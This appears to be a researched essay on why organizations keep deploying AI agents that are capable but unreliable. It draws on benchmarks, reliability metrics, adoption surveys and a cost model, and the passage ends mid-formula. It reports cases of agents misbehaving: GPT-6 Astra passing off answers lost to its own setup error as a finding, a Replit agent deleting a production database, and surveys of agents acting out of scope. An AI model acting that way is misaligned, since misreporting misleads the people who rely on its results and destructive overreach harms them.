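# Why organizations keep adopting highly capable but unreliable AI agents

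## What capability and reliability mean for AI agents, and how far apart they are

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps with tools, such as editing files or issuing refunds. A plain chatbot returns text for its user to act on, while an agent can open a customer's record, change it and go on to the next step itself. Firms and public bodies use agents to write software, answer customers, search the web and manage databases. Some agents now finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they also fail, sometimes on steps that person would find easy.

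OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra illustrates the gap between capability and reliability. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that it set a record on the mathematics part of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). OpenAI says the model can take over office chores such as filling in online forms, updating customer records and troubleshooting software on screen. Epoch AI's staff then gave it a piece of their own work, a pilot experiment that involved testing other AI models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the agent set the limit on how much text the tested models could process too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do.

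Anyone can set a limit too low. The second step should worry an employer because what the agent returned looked like a result. Many employers give work to agents that can do much of what an expert does, even though nobody can say beforehand which outputs will contain a mistake of this kind. Whether that is sensible depends partly on an agent's capability and reliability, which people tend to conflate when they ask how good it is.

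### Capability, reliability and jagged performance

Capability is what an agent can do at its best, and developers usually report it as the share of test tasks it completes. Reliability is how consistently and predictably an agent works, how well it copes with small changes, and how little harm it does when it fails. A pocket calculator is very reliable but can do very little. Current agents tend to be the opposite, though the gap between capability and reliability is much wider for some aspects of reliability than for others.

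Jagged performance means strong results on some tasks and failures on others that look similar. Outsiders have trouble predicting which tasks an agent will fail, a problem the economist Joshua Gans has modelled formally. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", covers how coding agents perform in its researchers' daily work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives two of the figures. The agents completed 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a finished model. Both are computer work for the same employer, and a manager could not predict the difference from the job descriptions.

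The weak spots also move as models improve. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, argues that for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors". Mollick asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with no public instructions into a game console, and it produced six working games on the first try. Asked to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, it made a website in which Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game. Each repair took minutes once Mollick complained, but the agent caught none of the problems itself. These trials come from one enthusiast who was there to object, and the botched experiment at Epoch AI suggests that plain errors have not gone away everywhere.

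Jaggedness is variation in an agent's performance across different tasks, while inconsistency is variation across attempts at the same task, and an agent can have one fault without the other. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives results for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the rest. An employer who learned which tasks fell into which group could give the first group to the agent and the second to people, but this sorting wouldn't help with the third.

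### pass@k and pass^k

Two statistics put numbers on inconsistency. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The same agent can look nearly infallible if it has to succeed only once in several attempts, and rather poor if it has to succeed every time. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 99.97% chance (1 − 0.2^5) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but only about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of succeeding in all five.

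That example depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If the agent instead always solves four tasks out of five and never solves the fifth, its average is still 80%, but pass@5 and pass^5 are also 80%, because repetition changes nothing. Real agents fall between these extremes. If we take METR's three groups for GPT-5 and simplify by treating the uncertain third as coin tosses, the average is 50%, pass@5 is 66% and pass^5 is 34%. An agent that tossed a coin on every task would have the same average, but a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%. These two agents would be very different to work with, and the average success rate alone doesn't show the difference.

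The statistic an employer should use depends on whether a person or program can pick out a successful attempt. A mathematician with a proof checker can run an agent five times and keep the proof that passes, so pass@k is the relevant number. An airline whose agent sends refunds straight to customers' cards cannot choose among attempts, so every attempt counts, and a problem in one step can disrupt later ones.

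### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University have made the most thorough attempt to measure reliability as a separate property. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control judge whether a system is dependable, found the same four concerns in each field, and turned them into twelve metrics.

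| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of one task go the same way | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; time and money used |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when conditions change | Tool faults; altered data formats and interfaces; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence is a guide to its results | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
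| Safety | Whether the agent keeps to its limits, and how bad the breaches are | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of violations |

The three predictability metrics are calibration, discrimination and the Brier score. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the extent to which an agent gives correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. An employer needs this to set a confidence threshold and send every answer below it to a person. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination by averaging the squared gap between stated confidence and the result.

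The group wanted these metrics to be independent of accuracy, their term for the success rate, so outcome consistency compares the spread of results over repeated runs with the widest spread possible at that success rate. With five runs, the published formula gives a task full marks if all five end the same way and slightly less than zero if even one differs. The overall score is therefore close to a count of the tasks on which all five runs agreed, and an agent that failed every task every time would get a perfect score.

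Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that involve browsing, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. Each agent ran each task five times. They also reworded every instruction in five ways, injected faults into the tools with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats the tools used. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and had a language model check the transcripts for broken rules.

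Accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of releases, while overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on GAIA. *New Paper*, an essay on the results by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, puts outcome consistency at between 30% and 75% across the models, so even the more consistent agents often failed at tasks they had just completed. Larger models were frequently less consistent than smaller ones from the same family. The group guesses that this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents also coped well with crashed servers and tools that timed out, but did markedly worse when someone rephrased a request. This pattern would be strange in a person, and it is a problem for customer service, where customers phrase the same request in different ways.

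Newer models were clearly better calibrated, with Anthropic's models ahead on both benchmarks. Newer models also broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, and serious violations were rare among the leading models, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind of violation. However, discrimination mostly got worse on GAIA. An agent's confidence can match its accuracy on average without indicating which of its answers are wrong.

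The overall score is flat partly because of how the group built it. The score averages consistency, predictability and robustness but leaves out safety, so that an agent that does catastrophic harm 1% of the time can't earn a high mark by behaving well the other 99%. That is reasonable, but it means the overall trend doesn't reflect a marked drop in rule-breaking. Two of the three robustness metrics were also near their ceiling for most models, which left them little room to rise. The low consistency scores are harder to attribute to how the score was built.

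The evidence is also thin in places. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, so the group used the remaining 26. A single task therefore moves a score by almost four percentage points. Predictability was better on the clean set than on the full set for nearly every agent. The faulty answer key had marked correct answers as wrong, which made agents' confidence in them look like overconfidence, so some of the apparent unreliability came from the benchmark itself. Both the customers and the faults were simulated. The group also argues that tests like these would have given warning of real failures, such as the Replit coding agent that deleted a production database and the New York City chatbot that gave illegal advice, though it is easier to pick the right metric after the accident has happened.

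The version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning covers 15 models and reaches the same conclusion. The 14 models in the February version are all at least a year older than the best agents of December 2026, so its scores show a trend but are a poor guide to any product now on sale.

Rabanser and colleagues list ways their essay could be wrong, and two are important here. First, if the recent trend continues in a straight line, agents will be fully reliable in about three years. They doubt this because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much work as going from 90% to 99%. Second, reliability may stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They reply that an agent acting alone where the stakes are high would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy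 before its erratic failures stopped being a problem, and they do not think agents built on language models are on course to reach that.

Plenty of work is not high-stakes, however, and an employer may care less about the distinction between capability and reliability than the Princeton group does. An agent whose success rate on a routine job rises from 80% to 95% makes a quarter as many mistakes, so there are fewer to find, even if the remaining ones are just as hard to foresee.

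### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR's measure of capability is useful here because it includes a success rate. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed at a chosen rate. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. It runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The name causes confusion because a two-hour horizon describes how long the task takes a person, and an agent that succeeds is usually several times faster.

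The time horizon at 50% success has grown very fast. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. The AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) cites 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released a few months after GPT-5. In May 2026 METR added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks.

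Employers rarely want an agent that fails half the time, and the tasks agents can complete with 80% success are much shorter than those they can complete with 50% success. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which is less than a fifth as long. METR publishes no horizon for 99%. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could swing the result. METR does expect horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, which is an argument against the more pessimistic reading of the Princeton results. If METR is right, the jobs agents can do dependably are getting longer about as quickly as the jobs they can do at all, but from a much lower starting point.

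These lengths are less exact than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-5's horizon of 25 minutes falls in the range where difficulty barely changes, so a slight improvement in a model there could lengthen its horizon considerably.

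A bigger doubt is whether benchmark tasks resemble work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people grade the whole result. Figures from inside the AI companies suggest the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post in its series, reported in September 2026 that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company reported that agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. The two statements are compatible, because an agent can be capable of a task without completing it reliably.

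Extrapolating METR's measure to the best models of September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that this is 133 times the horizon OpenAI's internal data support at 80% success and 177 times the horizon Google's data support, which puts those horizons at roughly 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios are uncertain because the 26.7 hours is estimated from benchmark scores, and real requests probably include some that no one could have completed. But a gap of two orders of magnitude would still be large after a sizable error. Comparing the 12 minutes with the 46% also suggests that task length is a weak guide to success in real work. Success falls only from 80% to about half when tasks are fifteen times as long, so agents must be failing a fair number of short jobs while finishing many long ones.

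METR has begun to address the problem. In November 2026 it updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that called for judgment. For instance, when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

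### Agents on an employer's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff scored the output against the criteria they would use to judge a human colleague. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of those criteria on average.

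Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65 percent as two-thirds of a worker. The items that the agents met may have been the easy ones. The agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. An employee who handed in the same work would have been asked to revise every task. Such output can still save time, but a person has to find and fix each fault first. Epoch AI did, however, drop chart-making from the test and now partly automates it, because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart in one try.

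Hong (2026) reached the same verdict on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November. None of the six models tested on real tasks from Epoch AI met the organization's standard for employees. The six included the two top models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so even the best benchmark results did not translate into acceptable work. In the October test, Hong and colleagues had found the agents better at clearly defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgment. These findings come from one small research organization with demanding standards and a handful of tasks, and a firm with more routine work could well get better results. But the tests are closer to an employer's situation than a benchmark is, because the people who graded the work were the ones who would have had to use it.

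### The human error rate

People make mistakes too, so an agent's error rate means little without the error rate of whoever would otherwise do the job. The common measures handle this comparison badly. METR, for example, bases its time for each task only on the people who completed it, so its benchmark counts agents' failures but not people's. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failed human attempts. This raised AI models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some people fail count as harder than the successful times alone suggest, but it hardly changed how long the horizons take to double.

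These comparisons also depend on who the humans are. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they start each task without knowing the project, as a new recruit or freelancer would. Someone who already knows the project would be quicker and would probably make fewer mistakes, so an agent that matches METR's contractors may still fall short of an existing employee. Epoch AI's test has a different problem, because a score of 100% represents what the organization expects of its staff, which may differ from what a given employee delivers.

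A useful comparison for an employer would test the agent and the current staff on the same tasks, with the same grader and every failure counted. Suppose clerks get 3% of refunds wrong and an agent gets 5% wrong. Replacing the clerks with the agent then adds two mistakes per hundred refunds, not the five that the agent's error rate alone would suggest. The agent's mistakes may also differ in kind from the clerks'. A manager usually knows which clerks are careless and which claims beginners get wrong, and a clerk who is unsure can ask. An agent with poor discrimination can report as much confidence in the refunds it gets wrong as in those it gets right.

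## What surveys show about pilots, deployment and trust

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and found that only 39% had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the job. Another 26% said they had nothing meaningful to compare it with. Of those who had evaluated an alternative, 83% preferred the agent, but all of their agents had reached at least the pilot stage, so the figure leaves out agents abandoned earlier.

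Surveys are the main evidence on who adopts agents and why, but their results vary widely. Estimates of the share of businesses that use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. Much of the spread comes from different definitions of adoption, from a single chatbot query in two weeks to agents working across a whole department.

### AI use in official statistics

The US Census Bureau has by far the largest sample. Every two weeks it sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses out of a pool of 1.2 million (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). The Bureau used to ask whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function,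 and the new wording raised the figure to about 18%, a larger increase than in the previous two years.

AI use has kept rising, from 17.3% of American businesses in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. About three-quarters of businesses therefore still report no recent use. Willison calculates a recent average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49. The share using agents must be smaller than 24.6%, because that figure includes firms that only use a chatbot to edit emails.

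Other estimates are much higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. That figure appears to come from the spending records of Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers probably adopt new software more readily than the average business. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. A public research council and two nonprofit bodies funded the work.

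But the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over three years. Similarly, in the Census Bureau's survey of late 2025 and early 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months.

### Pilots and scaling in McKinsey's survey

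Official statistics don't separate agents from other AI, but McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, does. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on an online survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, which McKinsey ran in May and June 2026 and weighted by each country's share of world output. The survey used the usual definition of agents and asked about chatbots separately.

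At organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% of respondents said they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations the figure was 22%, essentially unchanged. Scaling means spreading a system beyond its pilot, but most organizations that are scaling agents have not spread them very far. No more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single function.

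Most of the growth at large organizations seems to have come from those that had already started using agents. The share experimenting with agents or piloting them fell from 43% to 33%, while the share with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%. This fits the premise that organizations expand their use of agents even after trying them and presumably seeing them sometimes fail. At smaller organizations, 41% still had no agents.

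Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organization's operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before, although 80% of those who use AI at work said it had made them more productive. Both figures can be right, because the 80% does not show how much more productive people felt, and saved time raises profit only if the organization uses it. Neither figure is specific to agents, and chatbots remain the most widely scaled AI tool. Executives and senior managers made up 72% of the respondents who used AI in their jobs, so the productivity figure mostly reflects their views.

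Sixty percent nevertheless expect their organization to invest more in AI over the next year. Some have concrete reasons, as almost a third said their organization had decided against buying software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. Others may be relying on expectations, which have so far been inaccurate. In the 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

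The 2026 report covers which risks organizations are working to reduce, including inaccuracy, but not how many organizations AI errors have harmed. The previous year's survey did ask about harm. According to CX Today's *McKinsey’s State Of AI*, 51% of organizations had experienced at least one negative consequence from AI, and 30% had experienced one from inaccuracy, the most common kind. Organizations that expanded their use between the two surveys therefore did so when negative consequences were already common.

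### Inside deployed agents

Executives know what their organization has bought, but they may not know what its agents are allowed to do. The best source on that is the study by Pan and colleagues from Berkeley, IBM Research, the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and other institutions. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agent systems, 14 in production and 6 in late pilots. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 responses about systems in production or pilots.

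Respondents could skip any question, so the headline results come from far fewer than 306 people:

| Finding | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Use agents to increase productivity | 80% | 66 |
| Allow at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 |
| Rely on people to evaluate the agent's output | 74% | 31 |
| Rank core technical performance as the top challenge | 38% | 29 |

Teams' reasons for using agents suggest that they don't choose them for their dependability. Reducing the hours people spend on a task was the most common reason after productivity, at 72%, while only 12% mentioned reducing risk.

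The last two rows should be read with care. Respondents could choose several ways of evaluating an agent, and 52% also used a language model as a judge, so the 74% who used human review include teams that combined it with other methods. Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the top challenge, but the survey category behind this conclusion also includes scalability, speed and limits on computing power. Eleven people ranked that category first. The interviews support the conclusion better than this number does, because they describe in detail what teams do to keep an unreliable agent from causing problems.

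Mostly, the teams limit what the agent can do. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a workflow that people had set in advance. An agent that handles insurance approvals, for instance, looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but cannot change their order. Another agent investigates faults in live computer systems and writes bug reports, but it cannot change anything, so an engineer has to act on the report. A third rewrites old code inside a copy of the real system, and its changes go live only after passing software checks. Only one of the 20 agents could explore freely, and its team kept it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes stay contained.

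The step limits fit this pattern. Of the deployed agents, 47% ran for fewer than five steps before a person intervened, whereas the prototypes and research systems in the full survey tended to run for longer. Pan and colleagues infer that teams restrict agents more tightly as the agents get closer to real use. Another possible explanation is that the more ambitious prototypes are never deployed. In either case, the agents that reach users have less freedom than the ones in demonstrations.

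Such agents are still worth having, even when a person has to check their work, because doing the task without them is slow and expensive. Two-thirds of respondents could wait minutes or longer for an answer. Interviewees said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than assigning the task to a colleague, particularly when the team is short of staff. They also said that the running costs are negligible compared with the pay of a doctor or senior engineer.

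These are probably some of the better-run deployments. Pan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks and at events about agents, and teams with an embarrassing failure had little reason to volunteer. The study is also old for this field. Most of the interviewed teams used closed models, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and teams with the agents of late 2026 may allow many more than ten steps. But teams don't automatically loosen the restrictions when they get a better model. Some found that upgrading broke an agent that had worked, and kept the old model running beside the new one.

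### What managers mean by trust

Managers' stated trust in agents varies even more across surveys than their reported use. Lichtenberg (2025), in *HBR*, reported that 6% of companies fully trust AI agents with core business processes. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reported that 66% of decision-makers trust agentic AI. Much of the difference comes from the questions, since the 6% figure counts only full trust, and only for core processes.

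The 6% comes from Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' *From the Edge to the Core*, which the automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services sponsored. In July 2025 the magazine's research arm surveyed 603 of its readers who help make technology decisions, all at organizations that had at least considered using agents. Each had to choose the best description of their organization's current trust in agentic AI:

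| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Fully trusts it to handle core end-to-end processes autonomously | 6% |
| Trusts it for supervised uses or complex, noncore processes | 39% |
| Trusts it with limited or routine operational tasks only | 43% |
| Does not trust it for business operations | 8% |
| Don't know | 4% |

The first answer sets a very high standard. One of its examples was handling all of procurement, from finding a supplier to paying the final bill, without supervision. A manager who thought highly of agents but wanted a person to approve each payment would have to choose another answer. In the same survey, 72% agreed that their organization sees the benefits of agentic AI as outweighing the risks. The two results are compatible if most of these managers were thinking of the limited uses they had just chosen. Only 9% of the organizations had fully deployed agents, while half were piloting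 or exploring them.

The 66% comes from a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries for the software company SAS. It measured trust in agentic AI generally, which doesn't show whether respondents would want an agent to handle a specific task such as payroll. Nearly 90% of the same respondents said agents play some decision-making role in their organization. The Census figures are much lower, but "some role" can include minor uses, and decision-makers who answer a survey about AI don't represent businesses as a whole.

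Surveys suggest that trust has been falling as use spreads. *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job*, a survey of 900 chief executives for Dataiku, which sells an AI platform, found that confidence in deploying agents at scale had dropped from 41% to 31%. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported that this share fell from 75% to 56% between July and August 2026 in surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat.

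VentureBeat's question was narrower than that headline. It asked whether organizations let some changes to live systems go ahead based on automated test results, without human review, or were building systems to permit this within a year. The 56% consists of the 32% that already allowed this for specific low-risk agents or changes and the 24% that planned to. Both figures leave out organizations with no autonomous agents. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

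A change that large in one month is suspicious. VentureBeat surveyed a different group of self-selected readers each time, and the 140 in August included more people with the final say over purchases. Plumb points out that the figure also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%. But the share using OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month, and companies seldom switch tools that quickly, so the two surveys probably reached rather different companies. The August answers are more useful on their own. They suggest that about a third of this group lets agents make certain changes unreviewed and a somewhat larger share refuses to.

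### How often agents go wrong at work

Managers who distrust agents may be drawing on experience, though the surveys hardly agree on how common bad experiences are. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covers about 500 organizations, with respondents responsible for AI governance, risk or investment. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) reports on a Harris Poll survey of chief information officers for Dataiku. Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) reports on a survey by the analyst firm EMA. Economist Enterprise (2026) surveyed business decision-makers with support from Rubrik, which sells data security. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, describes a survey by the consultancy EY.

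| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | About 500 organizations | An AI-related incident | About 8% |
| The News International | 685 chief information officers in eight countries | An agent broke company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers | 31% |
| Plumb | VentureBeat readers whose organizations test before release | An agent or AI feature passed internal tests, then failed in front of customers within the past year | 61% |
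| Mascellino | Enterprises | An agent acted beyond its intended scope | 65% |
| Economist Enterprise | More than 800 business decision-makers | A disruptive agent-related incident | 98% |
| Quinn | Almost 1,000 executives | A financial loss from AI-related risks | 99% |

Figures of 8% and 99% cannot reflect the same failure rate. Definitions explain part of the gap, since an agent can exceed its scope without anyone calling it an incident. The choice of respondents also matters, because someone in charge of AI risk may apply a formal definition of an incident or may prefer not to report many. The two figures near 100% come from organizations that sell protection or advice about such risks, although McKinsey also sells advice and reported 8%. Nearly universal agreement usually means that the question was very easy to say yes to.

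Dataiku's result is the most informative about agents, because it specifies both a broken rule and an effect on the business or its customers. But 31% is the share of information officers who have seen this happen at least once, so an organization with one bad refund in a million agent tasks counts the same as one whose agent fails every day. None of the six figures is an error rate, so none can be compared with the rates that researchers measure in tests.

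The national differences are also hard to interpret. In Britain, 53% of information officers had seen such a violation. British firms may govern their agents badly, use them more, or notice and admit more of what goes wrong.

### The 95% failure rate and Gartner's forecast

People often cite two other numbers as evidence that companies are wasting money on AI. The first, that 95% of corporate AI projects fail, traces back to *The GenAI Divide*, a report of preliminary findings that Aditya Challapally and three colleagues published in July 2025 with Project NANDA, a research initiative at MIT. The report draws mainly on executives' accounts, from interviews at 52 organizations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at conferences.

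The figure is a share of organizations, and it covers AI tools built for a specific task. About 60% of organizations had looked into such tools, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into production with a lasting effect that users or executives could point to. The other 95% includes the 40% that never looked into them and the 40% that did but ran no pilot. A quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded, which is still a poor result but five times the rate in the popular version. The sample is small, and the report predates the agents that large firms were scaling in 2026.

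In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or weak risk controls. Nobody can check the forecast until then, and use of agents could grow even if it comes true. For example, a company might start ten projects, cancel four and expand the other six. Cancelling a disappointing pilot is also a sensible response to unreliability, since companies run pilots to find out whether agents work well enough.

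Gartner's more recent data suggest that some companies cancel too few AI projects. Gross (2026) reports in *Fewer than 25% of enterprises have scaled AI successfully* that firms can struggle because they don't know how to measure a project's success or when to shut it down. If no one has decided what counts as failure, an unreliable agent can stay in use without anyone concluding that it is worth keeping. In surveys that count deployments, this would appear as continued adoption.

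### Confining agents and tolerating their errors

An organization that uses an unreliable agent can give it work in which mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, or it can accept that some serious mistakes will get through. Both kinds of organization would give the same answer in a survey of adoption.

The IT department at Amplitude, a software company that Harvard Business Review Analytic Services interviewed, chose seven simple, low-impact jobs for an agent, such as adding new users to online teams. Those jobs had made up 40% of its support tickets, and the company says the agent has freed 40% of the team's time. Someone who is added to the wrong online team can ask to be moved, so an agent that made this mistake fairly often could still be worth using. Its error rate would be weak evidence that the company had been reckless.

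Jotform, which makes online forms, accepts more risk by letting an agent on its website answer customers directly. Around 20 support staff stopped answering customers and began reviewing the agent's conversations. They look for common problems and give the agent new tools to solve them. This improves later answers, but reviewers see a wrong answer only after the customer has received it. That may be a good trade-off for questions about online forms.

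Most of the evidence suggests that organizations confine their agents. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed built limits into their systems, and 82% of the Harvard Business Review respondents trusted agents only with routine, supervised or noncore work. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents to McKinsey's trust survey named security and risk as the main barrier to scaling agents fully. Some organizations hold agents back altogether. In a Harris Poll survey of more than 800 senior data executives for Dataiku, 52% had delayed or blocked an agent because they could not explain its decisions. Dataiku's *7 career making AI decisions for CIOs in 2026* (2026) reports that 85% of the 600 chief information officers in a separate survey had seen gaps in traceability or explainability delay or stop AI projects.

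Yet only 19% of those data executives always require an agent to show its work before they approve it. In the Economist Enterprise survey, 90% said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. Among the British information officers in The News International's account, only 49% could produce a record of what an agent had done, and 68% said it would take more than a day to detect a malicious one. A company has to know about an error before it can decide to tolerate it, so "tolerance of errors" is too generous a description of these practices.

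The companies behind these last surveys sell tools for controlling AI, so they benefit if the problem looks large. But their results don't necessarily contradict those of Pan and colleagues, who talked to engineers about systems the engineers had built carefully and were willing to discuss. Chief information officers are also responsible for agents built by staff elsewhere in the company. In Britain, 87% of those surveyed called the rapid spread of such custom agents a direct challenge. A single firm can easily have both kinds, such as a read-only agent in engineering and another agent in sales that the chief information officer doesn't know about.

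## When an error-prone agent is worth using on a single task

Economists usually study automation one task at a time. In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's task-based model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine does it more cheaply than a person at acceptable quality. In a survey of the research, Restrepo writes that automation raises productivity by lowering costs, and that it takes work away from the people who used to do the task.

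In the model, even a small saving is enough for a firm to switch. If a clerk processes a form for $10 and software does it for $9.50, the firm gains by switching, the clerk loses the work, and the economy gains only fifty cents. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines like this, which are profitable for the firm but do little for productivity. An article from the World Economic Forum (2020) cites supermarket self-checkout, which cuts the store's wage bill largely because customers now do the scanning.

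The phrase "acceptable quality" is hard to apply to AI agents, whose work on the same task may be acceptable one day and wrong the next. To decide whether an agent is cheaper, a firm has to estimate the cost of its errors and of finding them.

### The gain from using an agent

*Cost-of-Pass*, a 2025 framework for comparing language models by what they cost to use, points in this direction. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) suggests adding the labour of an expert who reviews and fixes the output, and larger losses for catastrophic errors such as a misbooked airline ticket. For a single task, the average gain from using an agent instead of a person is

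gain = (H − A − C) − (e × m − h) × L − e × (1 − m) × R

- H is what a person costs to do the task, A what the agent costs, and C what it costs to check the agent's work.
- e is the agent's error rate, and h is the person's.
- m is the share of the agent's errors that the check misses, so 1 − m is the share it catches.
- L is the average loss from an error that gets through.
- R is the cost of redoing the work after the check catches an error.

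The first bracket is the saving before any errors. The middle term is the extra loss from errors that get through, which becomes a benefit if the agent and its checker together let through fewer errors than the person makes. The last term is the cost of repairs. The formula assumes that redone work is correct, that nobody checks the person's work, and that an error costs the same whoever made it.

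The break-even error rate is the value of e at which the gain is zero:

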